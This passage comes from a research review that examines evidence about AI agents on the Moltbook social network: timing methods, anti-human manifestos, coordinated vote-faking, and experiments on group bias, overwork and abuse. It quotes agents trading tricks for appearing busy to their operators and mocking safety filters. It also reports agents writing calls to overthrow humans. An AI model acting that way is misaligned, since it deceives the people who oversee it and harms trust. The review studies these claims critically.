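Among accounts with at least five posts, Li counts the two regular groups as autonomous (15.3%) and the two irregular groups as human-influenced (54.8%), and treats the remaining 29.9% as unclear. *When Agents Talk* cites this as an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence, which is accurate only if "active" means at least five posts. Of all the accounts in Li's data, 9.6% are in the human-influenced group and 2.7% are in the autonomous group.

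### Why an agent with a perfect timer can look human

Li acknowledges the lack of posts with known authors as a limitation. The method's error rate is therefore unknown, and simple arithmetic suggests it could be high.

Imagine an agent that wakes exactly every four hours, reads the feed, and posts on a fraction p of its visits, chosen at random. No person ever contacts it. The mean gap between its posts is 4/p hours and the standard deviation is 4√(1 − p)/p hours, so the coefficient is:

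coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

If the agent posts on half of its visits, the coefficient is 0.71, which Li would call mixed. If it posts on one visit in ten, the coefficient is 0.95. The agent would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to count as autonomous, although Moltbook's instructions allow it to skip posting. The coefficient can easily exceed 1 if an agent posts a lot on some days and very little on others.

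The shutdown in early February causes a bigger problem. The calculation, as Li describes it, removes very short gaps but no long ones. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full fourteen days, apart from a 44-hour break while the site was down, would have a coefficient of 1.02. If the break lasted 68 hours, as Li's timestamps imply, the coefficient would be 1.56. Either way, the method would label a perfectly regular agent human-influenced because Moltbook went offline.

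Li's results over shorter periods fit this. Among accounts that could be classified, 47.9% looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, after the restart, and 39.3% between 7 and 10 February, compared with only 15.3% over the whole fourteen days. But the shutdown can't explain all of the irregularity, since the share was just 9.2% from 30 January to 2 February.

The same problem affects Li's main evidence that the method works. Moltbook reset every agent's key during the shutdown, and Li expected this to separate agents that people were directing from those that ran by themselves. Among accounts that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But many of these accounts must have existed before the shutdown, so the long break would have made them look irregular whoever wrote their posts. The 36.9% also seems inconsistent with the 54.8% in the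 main results. It may come from an earlier version of the analysis, which covered ten days.

Li also gives two accounts of which agents came back first. In one, human-influenced agents did, as the 87.7% suggests. In the other, agents on a heartbeat "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people re-engaged. The second can't be right if every key had changed, because every agent would then have needed its operator's help. An early return shows that an operator was paying attention, but the operator might have reconnected the agent and then let it write on its own.

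Li also compared the timing with two other signs of human involvement, promotional or task-like wording and the type of X account behind the agent. Neither was clearly related to timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li concludes that the measures capture different kinds of influence, but the result is equally compatible with uneven timing having little to do with human influence. The paper is also inconsistent about the wording analysis. Li reports in the methods section that a language model rated all 226,938 posts, but in the limitations section gives the analysis's coverage of the extended data as 0%.

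The method can also miss human influence. If an operator adds "post a manifesto against humans" to HEARTBEAT.md, the agent will post manifestos at even intervals, and Li would class it as autonomous. The same is true of an agent given a hateful persona in SOUL.md. At best, the coefficient detects people who interrupt an agent's schedule, but it can't detect standing instructions.

### What later studies found about timing

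*Autoreflection* (August 2026) agrees with Li that a steady posting rhythm is good evidence of automation, since a person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But a broken rhythm doesn't necessarily mean that a person prompted the posts. The rhythm can also break because someone mentions the agent, the site limits its requests, its operator's laptop shuts down, or the operator runs out of tokens. The study examines three early agents and argues that no person controlling them could plausibly have kept up their patterns of activity.

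Zerhoudi and colleagues provide stronger evidence against treating irregular accounts as human. They rated 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active in March as irregular. Most had median gaps of under four minutes, and the busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts work in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, so their timing is erratic even though they are plainly automated. The results aren't exactly comparable with Li's because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, kept gaps shorter than a second, and classed accounts as irregular at a coefficient of 0.7 or above.

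Research agents don't always keep to a regular schedule either. The 20-minute timer in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* allows 504 sessions in a week, but each agent completed only about 400. The researchers sometimes changed the frequency after rate limits or server shortages. Their logs would be a good test of Li's coefficient because they know exactly what they told each agent.

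Li's 54.8% is therefore best read as the share of frequent posters whose posts came at uneven times. Some of their operators surely dictated posts, but the figure doesn't show how many.

### Six themes before and after the shutdown

Li also used timing to look for the origins of six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li found the earliest post or comment that matched a list of keywords, looked up the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before the shutdown and after the restart.

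| Theme | First author's timing | Before | After | Fall | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | mixed (0.881) | 0.43% | 0.06% | 7.2-fold | probably human |
| "My human" | not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% | 3.9-fold | suggested by Moltbook |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster religion | irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | 2.9-fold | probably human |
| Consciousness | irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | 2.5-fold | probably human |
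| Cryptocurrency | irregular | not given | not given | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Secret languages | not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% | 1.6-fold | mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but this means little because only four of the accounts that started themes could be classified. Since 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

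The first post to match a theme's keywords may also be about something else. Li's keywords for hostility include "humans are" and "obsolete", so "humans are asleep" would match, as would a post about obsolete software. The first match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Even when the first post is about the theme, later agents may never have read it. They could easily arrive at the idea of robot rebellion separately, from the same training text.

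Li treats the polish of the early posts as another sign of human writing. The founding post of Crustafarianism included the words "63 Prophet seats remain", which Li considers typical of human humour. Language models write this kind of deadpan joke on request, so the style is weak evidence of who came up with it.

Li labels a theme probably human if its first author posted at irregular times or if it became less than half as common after the restart. Anti-human posts meet only the second condition, because their first author's timing was mixed, with a coefficient of 0.881. (Li's abstract counts this theme among four that came from accounts with irregular timing, but the results list only three.) The share of anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%, and the second figure represents fewer than 140 posts. Li infers that the manifestos depended on people, who lost interest or had to rebuild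 their setup when the keys changed.

That may be what happened, but other things changed in the same week:

- The news moved on. Someone who staged a manifesto for attention on 30 January had less reason to do it on 5 February.
- Moltbook may have removed hostile posts or accounts. The agent behind the "TOTAL PURGE" manifesto had apparently disappeared from the site within days.
- The mix of posts shifted. Li found that casual social posts fell by 59.8% while technical ones rose by 33.4%, which would make talk about humans rarer even if operators behaved exactly as before.

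Moderation or a new mix of posts would reduce the number of manifestos no matter who wrote them. Many autonomous agents also soon stopped posting: of the 629 accounts that Li had classed as autonomous in the first ten days, 474 posted nothing in the days that followed.

Li's reading of the restart is also hard to prove wrong, because it treats both a fall and a rise in a theme as evidence of human involvement. Li took the drop in crypto keywords as a sign that people had been behind them, but concluded from the rise in promotional posts, from 20.1% to 28.0%, that people with something to sell had reconnected first.

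The dates add to the uncertainty. Li ends the "before" period at 17:35 UTC on 31 January, when the site supposedly went offline. But Wiz didn't contact Moltbook's maintainer until 21:48, and didn't discover that it could edit live posts until 00:31 the next day. Any posts from those hours fall in neither of the periods Li compares.

### Where "my human" comes from

Li attributes the phrase "my human" to SKILL.md, which suggests that agents share something they helped "your human" with. Very few posts follow that suggestion, however. Li found phrases such as "helped my human" and "my human asked" in 755 posts, or 0.33% of the total. "My human" appeared in at least 4.4% of posts in each period, so at most about one in thirteen of those posts contained one of the phrases Li searched for.

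The true share is somewhat higher, because the search misses stories about helping that use other words. But most agents that wrote "my human" were probably doing something else, such as introducing themselves or explaining why they had a free evening. They may have taken the phrase from SKILL.md but not the topic.

Li explains the fall from 17.2% to 4.4% by saying that the shutdown temporarily disrupted Moltbook's suggestions. Li gives no evidence for this, and agents that posted after the restart had presumably read the same instructions. The drop in social posts is a simpler explanation. New agents introduce themselves by describing their operators, and there were fewer introductions after the rush of new agents ended.

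The expression could have other sources. If OpenClaw's template files also refer to the operator as "your human", an agent would have seen the phrase before it visited Moltbook. Agents also see it constantly in one another's posts. People who run accounts in the voice of a cat or a dog have written about "my human" for years, although Field quotes Holtz's paper as saying such phrasing has "no parallel in human social media". Those pet posts would have been in a model's training data. Their joke is that the pet thinks it owns the person, which may be why the phrase sounds fond and slightly condescending when an agent uses it.

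Posts that matched any of Moltbook's three suggested topics averaged 38.2 upvotes, 4.9 times the 7.7 average for other posts. Someone browsing the top of the site would therefore have seen more of them than their 2.46% share suggests, although faked votes make averages from this period unreliable.

### Activity by time of day

Agents don't sleep, so a daily rhythm in their posts must come from people somehow. Zhang and colleagues found that posting peaked during North American and European business hours in the first nine days, and took this as indirect evidence that people run most agents interactively rather than leaving them on in the background.

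Operators can cause a daily rhythm in posting without writing or requesting any posts. Many run OpenClaw on a laptop, so their agents stop when they close the lid. Operators also tend to set up new agents while they are awake, and an agent often introduces itself within minutes. Thousands of agents joined during those nine days, so sign-ups alone could have produced much of the rhythm.

The rhythm is weaker over a longer period. Gautam and colleagues, using 78 days of data from the same archive, report only a "modest daytime elevation" between 05:00 and 14:00 UTC. Those hours are midnight to 9 a.m. in New York in winter, so they match daytime in Europe and Asia much better than in North America. This is consistent with the early peaks coming partly from a wave of new American users, but it could also mean that the operators changed.

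Agents vary widely in how they spread their activity over the day. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) plots the hours at which the 20 most active agents posted and commented, and rules out an even spread for every one. It measures the spread by entropy, which would be 4.58 bits for an agent equally active in all 24 hours. DaveChappelle came close, with 4.56 bits. PedroFuenmayor had 0.89 bits, equivalent to being active in fewer than two hours of the day. PedroFuenmayor's pattern could come from a person at a keyboard, a laptop that was briefly open, or a script that ran once.

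The timing of comments is clearer evidence. Among posts that got comments, the median time to the first one was 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' data and 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues'. People can't read posts and type replies that fast around the clock, so software must have sent most first comments. People could still have written the posts, or the personas behind the comments.

### A campaign for "liberation"

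Li concludes that one person used a script to run four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. The four accounts wrote 32.4% of all the comments collected up to 5 February, and they posted almost all of theirs on that day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

Three of the four also each wrote one of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. EnronEnjoyer wrote "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", SlimeZone wrote "Awakening to Autonomy", and MilkMan wrote a post whose Chinese title means "Path to Autonomy". Their scores ranged from about 586,000 to 731,000, but Zhang and colleagues counted only 27,269 agents on the site. The votes were almost certainly fake, and another agent had published working code for casting 50 votes at once.

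So these calls for freedom from humans probably came from one coordinated operation, and their popularity isn't evidence of what other agents thought of them. Li did find one sign against a single operator, since the four accounts' comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts. A model may well have written the posts, but somebody seems to have put a lot of effort into promoting them.

One of Li's clusters shows a cruder campaign, with 118 identical posts that read "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". The posts use hostility to humans only as a slogan for trading upvotes. Li's method labels the accounts that posted them very irregular and therefore human-influenced, although a script most likely posted the 118 copies.

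### What a prompted post can still show

Even if people prompted most of the hostile posts, models still complied with the prompts. Willison was entertained by how the bots prompted one another to talk like machines from a classic science fiction novel. When an operator types only "be crazy", the model adds the claim that humans are rot or the call for the purge to begin, so it is useful to know how readily models write such things.

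How much a post reveals about a model depends on what the person did. A post that someone typed by hand is not evidence about any model. If an operator dictated the exact words, the post shows only that the model would pass them on. If the operator dictated only the topic, the post reveals more, because the model wrote the arguments and the insults. But an operator can ask several models, or ask the same one ten times, and publish the worst answer. The post then shows that a model can produce such text, but not how often it would.

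An agent with default files and no instructions would best show what models write when left alone. The software engineer @0xCygaar believes that such an agent "just posts random AI slop", according to The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?*. He gives no data for this or for his guess that people wrote most of the top posts, but his description matches most of the site better than the screenshots do. Stewart told Field that AI scheming is a real concern, but that Moltbook isn't "a very clean experiment" for observing AI behaviour, because people can steer their agents with prompts.

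Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that we ask about causes and effects instead of whether an agent means what it writes. If an agent complains that its human makes it work on a tedious cryptocurrency site, we can ask whether the site exists and whether the agent is working on it. A complaint that a person dictated or the model made up fails this test, but it can still have real effects. Alexander imagines someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde and pillages the local bank.

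*When Agents Talk* points out that malicious posts are dangerous whether an agent or a person wrote them. The same applies to manifestos, because an agent that fetches the feed receives the text of a post without any record of how much a person contributed. A staged call to overthrow humanity therefore enters the agent's context in the same form as a sincere one.

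## Experiments on how agents treat humans as a group

Experiments can test how a user's treatment of an agent affects its behavior, because researchers can change that treatment and keep everything else fixed. A Moltbook post can't show what the agent would have written if its operator had been kinder. An agent that treats a group badly in an experiment may have formed a lasting attitude, but it may also be playing a part that the prompt suggests or reacting to the wording of the questions. Using an agent doesn't change its model's weights, so an attitude can outlast a session only if the agent's files preserve it.

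### Dividing points between groups

Social psychologists use the minimal-group task, which dates from Henri Tajfel's experiments around 1970, to study how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They sort people into groups at random, tell them only which group the others are in, and ask each person to divide points between two others. People tend to give more points to members of their own group.

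In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the task with 64 agents, all using gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the first version, the agents formed two groups of 32. In the second, all 64 belonged to one group, and the researchers told them the other group was entirely human.

Each agent divided points by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. In one table, column 7 gives both recipients 12 points, while column 1 gives 18 to the member of the agent's own group and 6 to the outsider. A lower column number therefore means more favouritism. Two other tables make favouritism more or less costly to the outsider. As a baseline, agents also divided points between two members of the same group. The average choices were:

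| Outsider's loss compared with own member's gain | Both recipients from the same group | Own group against other agents | Own group against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| about double | 6.7–6.8 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| equal | 6.8–6.9 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| about half | 6.5–6.8 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents clearly favoured their own group over other agents. In the equal table, an average near column 4 means about 15 points for their own side and 9 for the other. The double table is the strongest evidence, because favouritism there lowers the total. In column 5, the agent's own side gains 4 points and the outsider loses 5. In the half table, favouring either recipient raises the total, so some agents may have moved away from the middle partly for that reason.

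The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating people fairly that the model learned in training. The favouritism returned when they led agents to doubt that the other group was human. Average choices then ranged from 6.5, just off the midpoint, to 2.2, a stronger bias than agents showed against other agents. Outsiders could manipulate such beliefs, but a simple safeguard the researchers tried brought the choices back to the midpoint.

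The study's title therefore overstates its results. The agents treated recipients evenly when they believed the recipients were human, and gave less to those they believed were software. This bias could harm a person whom an agent mistakes for software, but it isn't hostility to humans.

The agents were also playing a role, since their profiles described them as pupils at a boarding school and the task addressed each one as "Student". The published profile and task prompts never mention that they are AI. One agent explained that it gave 19 points to "my classmate" and took 14 from a student in the other group because it wanted to support its own side. A language model continuing a story about rival school groups could easily write this without having any view of AI agents or people.

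*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the favouritism is robust. Wang's agents could not keep points for themselves, so they gave up nothing by favouring their own side. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models with and without the option to keep points. Among the twelve models with a strong effect, the group label alone typically widened the gap in favour of the agents' own side by about 6 points when they divided ten points between two others. When they could keep points for themselves, the effect fell to about 2. For gpt-4o-mini, the model in Wang's experiment, it fell from 2.7 to 1.5. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no label effect in either version.

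The wording mattered too. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of agents that gave everything to one side from more than half to a quarter. Chen concludes that a free choice "invites the model to act out its group membership". That makes role-play a better explanation of Wang's result than lasting loyalty to other agents. The result also may not hold for current models.

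Chen's agents did learn from what they saw, however, and applied it to strangers. After ten rounds of play in groups of four, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to unfamiliar agents with their own group's label. When Chen scripted a history in which an agent's own group favoured the other group, all 15 models did the same.

When a member of the agent's own group cheated, almost every model gave the cheat nothing, but 14 of 15 changed their treatment of other members by less than a point. But when two members persecuted the agent for five rounds while the rest went along, 12 of 15 models became much less generous even to members who had taken no part.

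This result is mildly reassuring about an agent with one rude operator. But Chen's agents had already played ten rounds with other members of the group, while a personal assistant may have no other human to compare its operator with. The groups also had arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, and none consisted of humans.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether models respond differently to AI and human participants. They told 12 open-weight models that they were AI assistants in a study with other AI assistants and people. Each model then saw seven participants agree on a wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4% when they were labeled as AI and 11.8% when labeled as human.

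The difference between 13.3% and 11.8% could easily be chance. Models followed an arbitrary rival colour group far less often, only 4.2% of the time. They gave some extra weight to other AI systems but didn't discount people as outsiders. The preference for AI was no longer statistically significant when Soffer and colleagues had the models reason before answering.

### How one user's treatment changes an agent

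None of these experiments varies how a person treats the agent. The best-known experiment that does was prompted by Moltbook, where some agents had brought up Marxism and won wide support, according to Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026). Jeremy Nguyen, one of the researchers, wondered whether agents might lean toward Marxism because they work hard for no reward.

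Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. They then varied four things independently:

- **Work:** the manager accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
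- **Pay:** all workers earned the same, or pay differed because of performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-operated system.
- **Manager:** the manager was respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** the agent heard nothing about consequences, or learned that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Afterwards the agents rated political statements from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system, and the biggest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet, unlike the other two models, also became more favourable to unions, redistribution and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment.

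The changes were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, or about 2% to 5% of the scale. They look larger when measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which reached −0.6 for Sonnet. If Sonnet's answers moved by 0.3 points, their standard deviation was only about 0.5, so they must have varied little between sessions. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) greatly overstates these changes when it reports that mistreated agents "turned to Marxism".

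"Mistreated" is also a poor description, because the manager's tone and the fairness of the pay made no big difference. This counts against the simplest explanation of the complaints on Moltbook, which is that rude operators make agents resentful. Pointless revision did have an effect, and it is closer than rudeness to the story of the 47-page PDF. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of work from the effect of the manager's refusal to explain, because the agents that revised most also got the least useful feedback.

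The survey included no questions about what the agents thought of humans, and someone can want to restructure society while thinking highly of the people in it. The researchers also asked the agents for tweets and opinion pieces. In these texts, the words most typical of the repetitive condition were "unionize" and "hierarchy." Those words express complaints about an employer or a system, and opinion pieces about bad jobs have their own stock phrases.

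Hall and colleagues suggest that the agents may be taking on the persona of someone doing grinding work. They also found signs in the agents' writing that some knew they were in a study. Both points favour role-play over a real change of view. In a further 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future instances of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. On average, those with notes from the repetitive condition still expressed less faith in the system, which complicates the role-play explanation.

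The notes were rarely political and mostly described the work. In one, Gemini told its successor to remember "the feeling of having no voice" and "simply execute the task as given". A new agent that reads such a note may just be resuming the role it describes. Whether the agent is playing a role hardly matters to an operator, because a role that it resumes every time it opens its files works much like a lasting attitude. But the researchers encouraged reflection by asking for the most important things the agent "noticed, learned, or realized". An ordinary note about how to format a summary might carry much less of the effect.

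Verbal abuse has a more obvious effect on agents. For *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 448 five-turn conversations with eight models. In most of them, a user with a harmless request moved from frustration to insults and then to sustained abuse. By the fifth turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had unconditionally ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four models never did. Claude Fable 5 always offered further help but did visible work on the task in only 7 of its 48 final replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

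Almost all the unconditional endings came at the fifth turn, so the models were responding to the abuse as it built up or got worse. Guey and colleagues didn't open a new session afterwards or ask the models about anyone else, so their results only show how models treat an abusive user during the abuse. A model that stops helping one person may be just as helpful to the next.

The memory experiments by Liang and colleagues, which earlier showed agents turning single requests into standing rules, do include a new session. In one experiment, a user described being hurt by feedback that had let errors through, and the agent wrote a note about it. In a later session, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments when it had such notes, compared with about 1% without them. The note carried over a lesson from one conversation about how to treat that user, who had effectively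 asked for strictness, rather than an opinion of people in general.

### A direct test of overgeneralisation

No published study appears to have tested directly whether an agent draws conclusions about humans from its own operator. Hall and colleagues varied the treatment but asked about society, while Liang and colleagues varied the memory but measured how agents did tasks. Combining the two designs would be fairly simple:

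1. Write scripts for several dozen simulated operators, half of them curt and half kind. Give them the same tasks, with the same rate of success.
2. Assign each operator a copy of the same model with the same default SOUL.md, and let the copy keep notes.
3. Start new sessions in which some copies have their notes, some have full transcripts and some have no memory.
4. Ask each copy one neutral question, such as how many of 100 messages from a given person would be curt. For some copies that person is the operator, for others a typical person who runs an agent, and for others a farmer who has never used a computer.

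Each copy should answer only one question, because asking about the operator first would suggest that the operator is relevant to the farmer. The copies without memory should answer similarly regardless of which operator they had. If they don't, information has leaked between sessions.

The result could be a single number:

generalisation ratio = difference in estimates for people in general / difference in estimates for the operator

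Suppose copies with curt operators expect 80 of every 100 messages from their operator to be curt, and copies with kind operators expect 10. If their estimates for the farmer are 34 and 27, the ratio is (34 − 27)/(80 − 10), or 0.1. A ratio slightly above zero would be reasonable, since an operator is one example of a person. But if a model already knows as much about curtness as it could learn from 99 typical people, one more person should count for only a hundredth of its estimate. The ratio should then be 0.01, and 0.1 would be ten times too high.

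Liang and colleagues distinguish between an agent that overgeneralizes when it writes a note and one that overgeneralizes when it uses the memory. After a request for a shorter summary, an agent might write "people don't read", or it might record the request accurately and draw an unsupported conclusion about people only when someone asks. Comparing notes with transcripts would show at which stage the mistake happens.

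The test also needs to check whether an unpleasant conversation lowers the agents' expectations of everyone. Some copies could receive the same curt messages from a supervisor they believe to be another AI agent. If they then expect more curtness from the farmer too, they haven't learned anything about humans in particular.

The researchers could test for role-play by showing a fresh copy the transcript as a record of another agent's work. If copies change their estimates only when they believe the transcript is their own history, they are probably playing a mistreated worker. To check whether the effect extends beyond questionnaires, the researchers could also have the copies write a summary for a stranger. An agent that has really come to expect impatience from people should write a shorter one.

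Another useful variation would keep the number of messages fixed but spread them over ten operators instead of one. An agent that generalises sensibly should change its estimate more after ten curt operators than after one. If the estimate changes by the same amount in both cases, the agent is counting messages and ignoring how many people sent them.

Persona needs to be tested separately from the notes, because a hostile SOUL.md could affect both the notes and the answers. In 20 pairs of agents, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) gave one agent either the memory or the persona of the other. Each transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having a slightly larger effect. The two aren't fully separable, since the donor's persona had shaped what went into its memory. A test of overgeneralisation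 could therefore give notes written under the default persona to agents with a hostile one, and vice versa.

Finally, the copies could write a forum post on any subject they liked, and the researchers could count the sentences that generalise about humans, using the rules that Xu and colleagues applied to Moltbook. If copies with curt operators complained about humans no more than copies with kind ones, the complaints would more likely come from the model's training text or posting habits on the forum than from the operator.

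## Whether agents amplify one another's claims about humans

Agents on Moltbook read one another's posts, so a complaint about humans could spread even if few agents had had trouble with an operator. Amplification means a claim becomes more frequent, more extreme or more widely held because agents read one another. That causal link is hard to establish because thousands of agents run on a few models and follow the same instruction file, so many would write alike without having seen each other's posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agreeable tone and uniform vocabulary on the site stayed the same when Moltbook rewrote its instructions, and they attribute both to the models.

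Agents can spread a claim by replying to it, reusing its wording elsewhere, or saving it in notes that they read in a later session. The claim can also end up in the training data of later models. People can spread it too by sharing screenshots, and agents may then respond to the attention.

### Replies

Agents rarely have conversations long enough to talk one another into a more extreme view. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments got no reply, and no thread went deeper than five levels. Discussions on Reddit often reach ten or more.

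Agents also seldom return a comment, although estimates differ. Holtz found that 19.7% of the links between agents ran in both directions. Feng, Huang and colleagues (*MoltNet*, 2026) put the figure at 2.9%, and Li at 1.09%. Li's figure is probably too low, because Li collected only 11.6% of the comments from the period, and a link counts as mutual only if the sample includes a comment in each direction. Even 19.7% is below the 30% to 70% that Holtz cites for human social networks.

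Li found 97.1% of anti-human content in posts rather than comments, but the dataset includes only about one in every eight or nine comments. If the missing comments were anti-human at the same rate as the collected ones, posts would hold about 80% of the anti-human content. A keyword search can also miss replies that support a manifesto without repeating its words. Xu and colleagues reproduce a post that called on machines to enslave humanity, to which one agent replied, without mentioning humans, "Finally someone said it about the Safety Filter shackles."

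A joke about one operator can lead to a claim about humans in general as other agents reply. In one thread, agents praised the office joke about looking busy, in which an agent spins its fan at full speed whenever its human walks in, and added their own tricks. One keeps a list of running processes on the screen, and another pauses before it answers a complex request. A third wrote, "Humans trust slow answers more than instant ones." Xu and colleagues picked out supportive comments, so these examples don't show how often this happens. The agents may also have just been playing along with the joke.

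Agreement can also be automatic. Holtz found 1,557 copies of a comment that begins "this hits different. i've been thinking about this exact". Under a manifesto, the comment would look like an agent's considered support, but a script could have posted it under any post.

Arguments between agents cluster in threads. Feng and colleagues used a model to label posts and comments that attacked another agent. Attacks made up 13.7% of comments under posts that were themselves attacks, compared with 3.6% under other posts. An early attacking comment was associated with a similar rise, from 11.1% to 25.9%. But some subjects provoke arguments no matter who comments first. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) includes a similar caveat about its own data, that reply links show association rather than cause. Feng and colleagues' labels also cover hostility to other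 agents, not to humans.

Li tried to measure how quickly the character of a post fades as agents reply. The analysis covers the 267 threads that got at least as far as a reply to a comment, and divides them by whether the timing of the first author's posts looked human-influenced or autonomous. Li then fitted exponential decay curves. If a quantity shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ) at each level, it halves every ln 2 / λ levels:

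- human-influenced threads: ln 2 / 1.19 = 0.58 levels
- autonomous threads: ln 2 / 0.97 = 0.71 levels, which Li prints as 0.72, probably because of rounding

Li concludes that AI dialogue has an "intrinsic forgetting mechanism". The numbers behind this are average word counts, and they don't follow the curves well:

| Threads | Words in the post | Words in a comment on it | Words in a reply to that comment |
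|---|---|---|---|
| Human-influenced, as measured | 119 | 65 | 16 |
| Human-influenced, if λ = 1.19 | 119 | 36 | 11 |
| Autonomous, as measured | 67 | 68 | 38 |
| Autonomous, if λ = 0.97 | 67 | 25 | 10 |

In the autonomous threads, comments were as long as the posts, although a half-life of 0.72 levels implies that they should have been much less than half as long. Li may have fitted a more complicated curve, but length would still be a poor measure of influence. The two-word reply "Humans forget" repeats a complaint about forgetful humans in full, whereas a 100-word reply about database backups doesn't repeat it at all.

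Agents converse little with one another, so they are unlikely to push each other to extremes over many turns. But the shortage of conversation is little evidence of whether agents read a post, leave no comment and write something similar the next day.

### Reused words and ideas

Xu and colleagues looked for this kind of borrowing by counting comments that reused labels such as "meatbags". They found such comments under 11 of 36 posts. Five of the commenters had not used such a label before.

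Those five are the best candidates for uptake, but they don't prove that the posts caused it. "Meatbag" is a stock insult among fictional robots, so the models had already learned it, and a post about human weakness might have prompted them to use it even without the example. Xu and colleagues had no comparison group of similar posts that lacked the label. The evidence would be more convincing if the five had later used the label in their own posts on other subjects. Xu and colleagues call the count an initial probe and state that their evidence doesn't establish causal spread.

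Even if the posts did influence all five agents, the label spread slowly, with 36 posts producing five new users in their comments, or about 0.14 per post. A disease outbreak can sustain itself only if each case produces at least one new case on average. For the label to meet that threshold, about six more agents would have had to pick it up without commenting for every one that used it in a comment. That is possible on a site where most readers never comment. But only 81 of the 10,943 generalisations about humans in the study used a label that reduces people to their biology, such as "wetware brains", so these labels hadn't spread far by April.

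*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested influence more directly. Whenever an agent commented on a post, the researchers compared that post with what the agent wrote before and after:

influence = average similarity of its next 20 posts − average similarity of its previous 20 posts

The researchers used software to measure whether agents' posts moved closer in meaning to a post after they commented on it. If commenting on a complaint about humans drew an agent towards the subject, the result would be positive. Across all the comments, the results centred on zero and were almost the same when the researchers replaced the post commented on with a random one from the same day. Votes had no visible effect either. Agents' later posts were no closer to their own most upvoted posts than to their least upvoted ones, and shuffling the votes at random made no difference.

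This is the strongest evidence against amplification on Moltbook, though the test could miss a small effect. For example, an agent's posts might have an average similarity of 0.2 to a complaint. If one of its next 20 posts repeats the complaint closely enough to score 0.8, the average rises by only (0.8 − 0.2)/20, or 0.03, even though the agent has adopted the claim. The random posts are also an imperfect comparison, because an agent may have read some of them without commenting. The test also requires long posting histories, and most accounts posted only a few times.

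Feng and colleagues compared the posts of 9,214 agents with the agents' profile descriptions, before and after each agent's most upvoted post. After that post, 71.0% of the agents wrote posts that were less like their descriptions than before, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that social rewards pull agents away from their personas.

However, the study doesn't measure whether agents moved towards what others upvote, and their drift away from their personas may have nothing to do with votes. New agents often begin by introducing themselves, in posts that naturally resemble their profiles, and then turn to other subjects. Similarity to the profile also fell during agents' first week, from 0.509 to 0.476, when measured without reference to any popular post. Token-minting messages could have added to the drop, since they made up 57.2%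 of all posts in the data and 96% of those on 9 February. A better comparison would use a randomly chosen post from each agent as the dividing point.

*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) found that a few authors wrote most of the posts making claims about agents as a group. If such claims spread easily between agents, many different accounts should take them up. The study looked for posts from late April and early May that spoke for AI agents collectively and did at least two of three other things: claim a shared situation, contrast agents with someone else, or assert what agents are owed or threatened by. Only 26 of 227 authors wrote any such post. Two of them wrote 44% of the 78 posts and five wrote 62%, so the other 21 averaged fewer than two each.

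These posts are about agents, but many imply something about humans, one of the groups most often contrasted with agents. Posts that made strong claims about agents as a group drew no additional comments once Cha and Kim accounted for the news event each post discussed. The exact shares are uncertain, because a second model confirmed only 19 of 50 posts that the first had labelled as strong claims. Cha and Kim planned to test for spread directly by tracing distinctive phrases from these posts across submolts, but they haven't yet done so.

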